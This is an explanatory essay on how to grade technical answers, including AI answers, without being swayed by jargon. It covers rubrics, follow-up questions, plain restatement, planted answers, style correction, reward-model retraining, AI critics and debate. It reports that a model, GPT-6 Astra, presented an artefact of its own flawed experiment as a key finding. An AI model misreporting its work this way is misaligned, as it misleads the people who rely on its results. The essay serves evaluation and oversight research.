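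Follow-up questions add little time. Cruz and Lombrozo paid participants at a rate of $10.50 an hour, and the payments imply about six minutes for two explanations with follow-up questions, compared with about four minutes for two without them in Study 2A. The difference is about a minute per short explanation, although the studies also differed in how many ratings participants gave. A page of technical argument would take longer.

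### Scoring claim by claim

Grading against a rubric puts most of the work on the person who writes it. A specialist lists the points a good answer should make and the errors it should avoid, and decides how much each is worth. The grader marks each item as present or absent, and keeps the total for accuracy apart from the total for delivery. A reference answer serves the same purpose if the grader compares the two claim by claim instead of asking whether they sound alike. This protocol addresses the halo effect, because a pleasing style can't easily raise the mark for a particular fact. (The conceptual-arguments dataset of Cooper and colleagues also separates correctness from clarity, but has no answer key.)

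*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) contains rubrics for 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, all based on real Reddit posts. Rubric items are worth one, two, three or five points. In one question, a user asks how bridges, which are entry points to the anonymity network Tor, can hide the use of Tor if governments can look them up too. An answer earns five points for saying that a complete list of bridges is hard to obtain, five for saying that some bridges disguise the traffic, and three for confirming that governments can find and block bridges. It also earns points for avoiding errors, such as the claim that bridges don't conceal the use of Tor at all. Every rubric also includes items on delivery, such as whether the most important information comes first.

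One of their scored examples shows why the totals should be kept separate. A user asks whether every step of an elaborate method for destroying sensitive files is necessary: move them into an encrypted vault, lock it, discard the password and shred the vault with a special tool. The method has a flaw, because moving a file into the vault deletes the original only in the ordinary way, and recovery tools may be able to restore it. An AI model's answer called the method "thorough" and discussed threat models, "defense-in-depth" and wear levelling on solid-state drives, but missed the flaw.

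The answer scored 24 points out of 43, or 56%. It earned all 13 points for delivery but only 11 of the 30 for accuracy. Three of the delivery points were for putting the most important information first. The answer received them even though it opened with a listed serious error, because under the scoring rules that item covers only where the main point appears, not whether it is right.

Another weakness of the scoring method is that it rewards empty answers. Meiklejohn and colleagues award points for every error avoided, so a blank page would earn 18 of the 43 points, or 42%. They chose this method so that every score would fall between 0 and 1. Giving points only for claims the answer makes, and subtracting points for errors, would work better for catching circular answers.

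Experts applied each rubric to one answer, and an AI model was then given written instructions for applying them. Its scores for accuracy correlated at 0.96 with the experts' scores, and its scores for delivery correlated at 0.78. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers had refined the instructions until agreement stopped improving. The gap still suggests that two graders can agree more closely on whether an answer contains a claim than on whether it says too much. But the benchmark did not test whether rubrics make human graders less susceptible to jargon.

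Scoring accuracy separately also helps little when graders have nothing to check the claims against. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers marked factual errors separately but still reported far fewer than the researchers found.

The drift question could have this rubric:

| The answer says that... | Points | Technical answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| the penalty keeps the model near its original behaviour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
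| the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar answers | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| staying near the original avoids most of those answers | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| the penalty fails in some particular case | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| the protection depends on how strong the penalty is | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Accuracy** | **10** | **1** | **9** |

If the rubric also gave five points for not claiming that the penalty makes reward hacking impossible, the technical answer's score would rise from 10% to 40%, even though the answer still explains nothing.

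The wording of the items matters as much as the points. If an item read "mentions KL divergence from the reference policy", only the technical answer would earn the points. Each item should describe a claim that could be worded in several ways, and the grader should have to identify the passage that makes it.

Good rubrics take a lot of expert work. Six researchers, each with more than ten years' experience, wrote the rubrics for HelpBench. For each question, one researcher drafted the factual items, sometimes starting from an AI model's draft, and another checked them, often making extensive changes. This effort makes sense when many answers share a question, but less so for a question that someone asks once. Each HelpBench rubric was used to grade 90 answers from 18 models. Rubrics also go out of date as products and research change.

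### When an expert's overall judgement does better

Medical schools have long argued over whether examiners should use checklists. In an objective structured clinical examination, candidates carry out clinical tasks under controlled conditions while examiners score them. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* sets out the usual arguments. Checklists make marking more objective because a panel of experts agrees on what candidates must do. But examiners often can't tell from a list of completed steps whether a candidate failed for lack of knowledge, skill or reasoning. A global rating, in which the examiner judges the whole performance, avoids this problem but leaves more room for subjectivity and bias.

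Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) concluded, in the words of their title, that *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. A plausible reason is that checklists reward thoroughness. A student who asks every question on the list gets every point, while an experienced doctor may recognise the illness early and skip half the questions.

Later evidence is more favourable to checklists. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians performing ultrasound scans of the heart, notes that earlier work favoured experts' global ratings. In this study, both methods distinguished between levels of skill, but the checklist was more reliable. The researchers suggest that their checklist did well because it scored items on a five-point scale, whereas most checklists allow only yes or no. They also point out that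 global ratings take less time, so examiners can assess more cases, which improves reliability.

Where global ratings did better in these examinations, the raters were experts who could tell whether a candidate was doing the right thing. The results don't support trusting a layperson's overall impression, which may reflect the candidate's vocabulary.

But even a good rubric can give a good answer too low a score. Suppose a third answer to the drift question gives the formula for the odds and uses it to show that a trick the original model hardly ever uses will stay rare. A specialist would see that this explanation is sound, but it would lose three points because it never mentions that the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar answers. Specialist graders should mark the rubric items first, then add an overall score and explain any large difference between the two. Other graders should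 keep to the rubric and refer to a specialist any answer that seems to make a relevant point the rubric lacks.

### Restating the answer in plain words

John Baez put the Bogdanovs' sentences into plainer terms, and a grading protocol can make this a regular step. Someone other than the grader rewrites the answer in everyday words, keeping every claim, adding none, and writing "no reason given" wherever the answer gives no reason for a claim. The grader scores the rewritten version, so she is less likely to miss a gap in the reasoning that a technical term seemed to fill.

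The technical answer to the drift question might become: "The penalty keeps the model close to how it started. This limits how hard training pushes it toward a high score, and so limits cheating. The answer gives no reason." A grader who gave the original answer a 6 might give this version a 4. The plain answer would change little.

Cruz and Lombrozo provide indirect evidence for this protocol. When participants in Study 3B put circular explanations with jargon into their own words, 77.7% of their versions contained no jargon. New readers in Study 4 rated these jargon-free versions only 0.14 points higher than restatements of plain originals, a difference that could be due to chance. Where the writer had kept some jargon, the advantage was 0.92 points. The benefit of jargon thus largely disappeared when writers dropped the terms. But the writers chose whether to keep them, and those who did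 may have understood more or written better. All the originals were also circular, so the results don't show how restatement would affect a good answer.

A rewriter can also change what an answer claims. A specialist who reads "it bounds over-optimisation of the proxy objective" knows why it does so, and may add the reason without noticing that the answer never gave it. An AI model could easily do the same. The grader would then credit the answer for the rewriter's knowledge. Some people also look for help when asked to use their own words. Cruz and Lombrozo excluded 22 of the 512 participants in Study 3B because each had given at least one explanation that obviously came from a web search or a language model.

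A rewriter can also damage an answer. Shortening "unusual answers that score well by mistake" to "unusual answers" would make the plain version read as a criticism of originality. Some terms have no short equivalent. Replacing "standard error" with "uncertainty" loses precision, so it is safer to keep such a term and define it once.

Meiklejohn and colleagues faced a similar problem when they reworded their Reddit questions to protect the people who posted them. An AI model wrote the first version, and the researchers checked and adjusted every question by hand to preserve its meaning. The reworded questions shared very few three-word sequences with the originals, so it seems feasible to reword text thoroughly without changing its meaning. But each question was under 1,000 characters and written by an ordinary user, and a technical answer would be harder to reword accurately.

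To find out how much the wording affects a grader, a rewriter can put the answer into plain words and then turn the plain version back into technical language. Different graders should mark the two versions, since someone who has read one will recognise the other. Any reason that the rewriter adds in the first step will usually appear in both versions, and any reason dropped will usually be missing from both, so a difference between their marks mostly reflects the wording. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same idea in reverse.

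That comparison can't show whether the rewriter was faithful to the original. To check this, two rewriters should work separately, and the grader should return to the original wherever their versions make different claims. If only one version of the technical answer says that the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar answers, the grader will find that the original doesn't say so. Two copies of the same AI model might well add the same reason that the original lacks, so at least one version should come from a person or a different model. This is probably the slowest protocol for a single answer because it requires two rewrites and a comparison, but the grader needs no rubric.

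The illustrative scores for the two answers are:

| Out of 10 | Technical answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried overall score | 6 | 6 |
| After a follow-up question | 5 | 6 |
| Rubric, accuracy only | 1 | 9 |
| After plain restatement | 4 | 6 |

The rubric separates the answers most, partly because the example was built with a rubric that lists nearly everything the plain answer says. But the rubric also gives the grader a specialist's knowledge, while the other two protocols leave her with only her own. She may realise that the technical answer explains nothing and still not know whether the plain answer's mechanism is correct. If that mechanism had been convincing but false, a follow-up question and a restatement would probably have left the plain answer's mark at 6, while a rubric could have caught the error.

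Graders who have a sound rubric should therefore use it. Without one, a follow-up question is the easiest way to catch a circular answer, and restatement is worth the effort mainly when the grader can't follow the original at all. None of these protocols requires graders to penalise specialists for using technical vocabulary. If the technical answer had given its reason in the same vocabulary, a grader with a well-written rubric would have credited it, and a faithful restatement would have preserved it.

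## Choosing graders, checking them and correcting their scores

Graders trained in the exact subject seem least likely to be fooled by empty technical terms, but they are scarce and expensive. Most organisers settle for graders from a closely related field, and then need to know how often those graders are wrong.

### Experts just outside their speciality

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied how experts grade AI systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports. They hired five graders, four of them computer scientists, and compared two ways of assigning questions. As "near-experts", the four computer scientists each chose five questions in or near their own areas from an existing list. As "deep experts", all five graders each wrote five questions on topics they knew very well. Four of the five graders served in both roles,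 so differences between individuals can't explain much of the result.

An AI judge marked the same reports, and one of its tasks was to flag irrelevant passages. Hwang and colleagues showed the graders 151 disagreements about relevance from 20 reports on which people and the AI judge had differed most, along with the AI judge's reasoning where it had given any. The graders could keep their own verdict, switch to the AI's or call the difference subjective. They firmly kept their own verdict only 15 to 17% of the time, both as near-experts and as deep experts. They switched to the AI's verdict more often as near-experts and called the difference subjective more often as deep experts.

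The reported p-value is 0.004, but the calculation seems to treat the 151 disagreements as independent when they came from 20 reports and at most five people, so the evidence is weaker than it appears. Some graders may also have been right to switch, because the AI's reasoning may have pointed out something they had missed, and there was no answer key to check against. But a near-expert who is unsure of a detail may accept a plausible explanation of it from the same kind of system that wrote the report.

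Hwang and colleagues also conclude that the AI judge resembles near-experts more than deep experts. When people scored the reports on the judge's own criteria, its overall preferences matched those of near-experts in 66.7% of 60 comparisons and those of deep experts in 58.7% of 75. That gap is about one standard error and could easily be chance. On relevance alone, the judge matched deep experts more often than near-experts (54.7% against 43.3%).

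They advise matching the graders to the purpose. Near-experts may be the better choice for predicting what a typical researcher would think of a report, but checking its details takes people who know the topic. For a technical safety question, the details usually matter most. Deep expertise is costly, though. Grading three reports criterion by criterion took about 90 minutes, or roughly $47 at the average wage of $31 an hour.

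Another way to get deep expertise is to test AI models on work the organisation already does. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with its own staff's tasks. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, and one attempt per task. The best two met 65% of the rubric items on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected the same work from a person or sent it back for revision.

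One of the failures would have been hard for an outsider to see. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who had run such experiments would suspect the length limit, but an outsider might well have found the result interesting.

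In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for employees either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Graders who knew the work therefore found a difference that the benchmarks had missed. But the exercise covers a small set of tasks at one organisation, and another employer might weigh the same faults differently.

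### Hiding the source

Graders who know that an answer came from an AI model, or from a famous professor, may grade it by the source's reputation. The usual remedy is to hide the source. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes an OpenAI test that did this. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience designed tasks that would take a person four to seven hours. AI models and other experts did the tasks, and a third group of experts graded the results without knowing which came from AI.

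Hiding an answer's source conceals the writer's credentials but not the style. The raters of the conceptual-arguments dataset found that it is often obvious when a model wrote a text. A grader who recognises the style can then let her beliefs about AI models affect her score. To check for this, an organiser can ask graders to guess each answer's source after they have scored it. If they guess much better than chance, hiding the source didn't work, and the organiser should compare the scores of answers that graders thought were written by humans with the scores of those they thought were written by a machine.

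Putting every answer into the same format helps, but it can damage some of them. Hwang and colleagues converted all their reports to one layout. People consistently ranked the reports of one system, Elicit, lower than the AI judge did, and the researchers suspect the conversion partly caused this. The correlation between the AI judge's ranking of the systems and the human ranking was 0.40 with Elicit included and 0.70 without it.

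Formatting matters even more when an AI model does the grading. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, lists or other formatting. On 30 pairs, four of the judges chose the formatted version 73 to 97% of the time, and two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. Two people and 30 pairs are too few to show that humans are indifferent to formatting, and the raters in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues strongly preferred lists. The AI judges were also models from 2025 or earlier. Even so, an organiser who uses AI judges should remove the formatting first, since doing so takes almost no effort.

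Hiding the source from graders also withholds useful evidence, such as a system's track record. The organiser can combine that record with the graders' scores afterwards.

### Planted answers

Organisers often check graders by measuring how often they agree with each other, but graders who are all impressed by the same jargon will also tend to agree. Agreement also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. Hwang and colleagues found that two experts gave the same verdict on 55% of pairs of reports when the reports came from six systems, several of them similar in quality, and on 73% when they came only from a strong system and a weak one.

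Planted answers are a better check. The organiser mixes in some answers already known to be right or wrong and counts how many of each the grader accepts. To test whether jargon sways the grader, a specialist writes a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question, each in two versions, one in plain words and one in fluent technical language. All four are needed because a grader who simply dislikes jargon would correctly grade a plain right answer and a technical wrong one. No grader should see two versions of the same answer.

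Suppose a grader marks 80 planted answers, 20 of each kind.

| Invented example | Planted | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, technical | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| Wrong, plain | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Right, technical | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Right, plain | 20 | 17 | 85% |

This grader's false positive rate is 45% (9/20) for technical answers, 20% (4/20) for plain ones, and about 33% (13/40) overall. The 25-point difference between technical and plain answers estimates the effect of the wording.

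The estimate is rough, however. With 20 answers in each row, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 28 points, so this grader might not be susceptible to jargon at all. Cutting the margin to 10 points would take nearly 160 wrong answers in each style, far too many to plant for one person. Pooling the results of ten such graders would give a margin of about 9 points, or somewhat more because they would be marking the same answers. A small set of planted answers can therefore show whether a group of graders is susceptible to jargon, but it can identify only the most susceptible individuals.

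No published study seems to have used this four-way design on technical answers. The nearest evidence comes from *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), which planted false AI scores instead of false answers. Twelve experts with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. For each rating, they then saw an AI judge's score and reasons, said how much they agreed with it, and could revise their own score. The researchers had changed some of the AI scores by at least two points. They had warned the experts that the AI judge could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it.

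The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, meaning that they rated their agreement with the score as 1 or 2 out of 5. They also rejected 10% of the AI scores that were about right. These two rates give a d-prime of about 1.1 in signal detection theory, so the experts could tell good scores from bad ones moderately well. They missed more than half of the errors partly because they were reluctant to reject any score. They caught larger errors more often, rejecting 55% of the scores that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two.

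They seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% of them where the AI score was deliberately wrong and 17% where it was about right. Of the scores they revised in the first group, 17% moved towards the wrong AI score. Their reluctance to revise protected them from wrong AI scores but also limited how much they could gain from accurate ones.

The true catch rate may be lower. Dong and colleagues originally altered 34 scores but discarded eight, because the experts' ratings left the right score unclear or because spotting the error took knowledge that the video didn't provide. Discarding such cases makes the test fairer, but some real errors are also ambiguous or need outside knowledge to spot. An organiser who plants errors should also expect to discard a good share of them, almost a quarter in this case.

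Collections of annotated errors can save some of the work of writing planted answers. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides flawed solutions whose errors domain experts have validated, including some errors that AI models made without being asked to. Its sources include GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and TheoremQA, a set of questions on applying mathematical theorems. Even people who knew both the right answer and the flawed one found it hard to locate some of the errors exactly, so a grader should get credit for rejecting a flawed answer even if she blames a neighbouring step. The errors don't represent those of an AI system that is trying to avoid detection, and since the collection was published in 2025, current models may have been trained on it. For human graders, the organiser would still need to write each solution in both styles.

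### Correcting for style

If graders can't avoid rewarding style, a statistician can try to subtract its influence afterwards, usually starting from the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Reward models use its formula to compare two answers. Chatbot Arena uses it to rank AI models from people's votes, estimating a strength for each AI model instead of a score for each answer.

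In August 2024, Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang added a term for style to Chatbot Arena's ranking. Their style features were the length of an answer and its formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. The same method would work for jargon. If *s* is a model's strength, *j* is 1 for an answer with jargon and 0 for one without, and *g* is the bonus that voters give to jargon, then

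P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−[(s_A − s_B) + g(j_A − j_B)]).

The statistician estimates the models' strengths and the jargon bonus together from all the votes, which is possible because each model uses jargon in some answers but not others. Suppose we have 600 votes between model A, which often uses jargon, and model B.

| Invented example | Votes | Won by A | Share won by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A uses jargon | 300 | 195 | 65% |
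| Both or neither use it | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Only B uses jargon | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| All | 600 | 330 | 55% |

A wins 55% of the votes, so without the style term its score is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. But when only one model used jargon, that model won 65% of the time, whether or not it was A. With the style term, the best fit is therefore a jargon bonus of ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, and no difference between the models. A seemed better only because it used jargon more often.

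That conclusion is correct if the jargon was decoration. But suppose an answer used technical terms only when it included a step that the other answer left out, and voters were rewarding the step. Then A gave the fuller answer in 300 cases and B in 100, so A is the better model, and the correction has removed what made it better. The votes would be the same under either explanation, and collecting more wouldn't show which is right, because jargon is the only feature of an individual answer that the formula includes.

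This overcorrection is most likely on hard technical questions, where a good answer often needs the terms. One way to limit it is to estimate the bonus separately, from pairs of answers that make the same claims in different words. If voters chose the technical version in 55% of such pairs, the bonus would be 0.20 instead of 0.62. The formula would then give A an advantage over B of about 0.13, and an expected 53% of votes when both answers are in the same style.

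The bonus can also be negative. Raters in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the jargon version of an everyday answer in 20.9% of pairs, which corresponds to a bonus of about −1.3. A correction based on that figure would raise the scores of models that use jargon. Nobody knows whether the figure would hold for questions the raters couldn't answer themselves, so the organiser needs to measure the bonus with the graders and questions used in the exercise.

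### Retraining on paired examples

Developers can also correct the reward model instead of the votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with existing training pairs in which people had preferred one answer to another. Where neither answer contained much jargon, they had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected one in technical language, then paired it with the preferred answer to train the reward model to favor the latter. They made similar pairs for length, list formatting, flattery and vagueness, mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, and trained the reward models further on the combined set.

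The reward models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs. Nearly all of the gain came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Disagreement fell by 3.4 points for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

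The two increases came from overcorrection. Before retraining, the reward models favored lists about as much as people did and favored flattery less than people did, so training them to penalize both moved their scores further from human preferences. Correcting for jargon carries a similar risk. The technical answer is the worse one in every new example, so a reward model could learn to treat technical terms as a sign of a bad answer. That might do little harm on the everyday questions the researchers tested, but it could lower the score of a chemist's correct answer. Adding jargon to the preferred answer equally often would teach the model to ignore the terms, which would be safer for technical questions.

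Retraining also makes a reward model match its graders' preferences more closely, including their mistakes. If graders of hard questions accept wrong answers because of the jargon in them, this would make the reward model worse.

### AI critics

An AI critic reads an answer and lists its faults for a human grader. Models are good enough at finding errors for this to be worth trying. On most of the datasets in *FindTheFlaws*, the leading models of early 2025 matched or exceeded a conservative estimate of human experts' performance.

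A critic can supply knowledge that a grader lacks. One video in the experiment by Dong and colleagues wrongly placed the copying of DNA in the first phase of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Cells copy their DNA before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI judge flagged the error.

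On ratings that the researchers hadn't tampered with, seeing the AI's comments reduced the experts' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points on the five-point scale. This probably overstates the benefit, because one of the researchers had set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. When the reference came only from the experts' original ratings, the gain was 0.05 to 0.10 points. The study also had no group that rated the videos twice without seeing the comments. The researchers take the experts' closer agreement afterwards as independent evidence that the AI helped, but people who have all read the same comments may agree more whether or not the comments are right.

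Having a person check a critic's verdicts can make the results worse. Suppose the critic marks 100 answers right or wrong and is mistaken about 20. A grader reverses every verdict she disagrees with, and like Dong and colleagues' experts, she catches 44% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the correct verdicts. She fixes about 9 mistakes and introduces 8, which leaves about 19. If the critic had made only 10 mistakes, she would fix about 4 and introduce 9, leaving about 15. At these rates, her changes help only if the critic is wrong more than about 18.5% of the time.

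It would be better to send the verdicts she disputes to a specialist. If 20 of the 100 verdicts were wrong, she would dispute about 17 verdicts, and about half of those would be wrong. A specialist who judged these 17 correctly would cut the mistakes from 20 to 11. The experts' rates come from scores for teaching videos and may not apply to technical answers, but the organiser can estimate the graders' own rates by planting false critiques.

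AI critics have their own biases. In a follow-up study, Hwang and colleagues had 15 researchers check whether the cited sources supported 80 claims in AI reports. The researchers and the AI judge agreed on 69% of the claims. In 85% of the disagreements, the AI judge had accepted a claim as fully supported and the person had not, so a grader who relied on that judge would have accepted too many weak citations. In Epoch's November exercise, models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to use different models as author and critic.

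Careful instructions can bring an AI judge closer to human opinion. Soumik had each judge score five criteria, reason step by step and compare the two answers in both orders, declaring a tie if the verdict changed. This made Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, agree with human preferences 11.5 percentage points more often. However, the people may have favored answers for their style, so agreement with them doesn't show that a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

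### Debate

A single adviser, human or AI, is dangerous if it is wrong and the grader can't tell, as the experiment by Jones and colleagues showed. Debate is meant to reduce this danger. Two AI models argue for different answers and can attack each other's cases, and a person decides between them. Supporters of debate expect a false claim to be harder to defend than to expose, which would give the honest side an advantage even when the judge knows less than either debater.

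When an answer relies on jargon, the opposing debater has good reason to say plainly that the terms add nothing, as John Baez did with the Bogdanovs' sentences. But a debater can just as easily dismiss a sound technical argument as empty, and the judge, like Goldman's novice, must then decide whom to believe without being able to assess the argument directly.

Experiments with debate have been fairly encouraging so far. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that people judging debates about stories they hadn't read picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw no debate. The debaters could quote the story, and the software marked which quotations were genuine. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. Both experiments used material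 that an ordinary reader can follow. But a question about AI alignment may have no text to quote from, and the judge may be unable to follow the decisive step however it is worded.

An organiser who wants to use critics or debate can test them by giving planted answers to all the graders but the help to only half, then comparing the two groups. The comparison should cover right answers as well as wrong ones, since hearing objections to everything may make graders stricter without making them more accurate.
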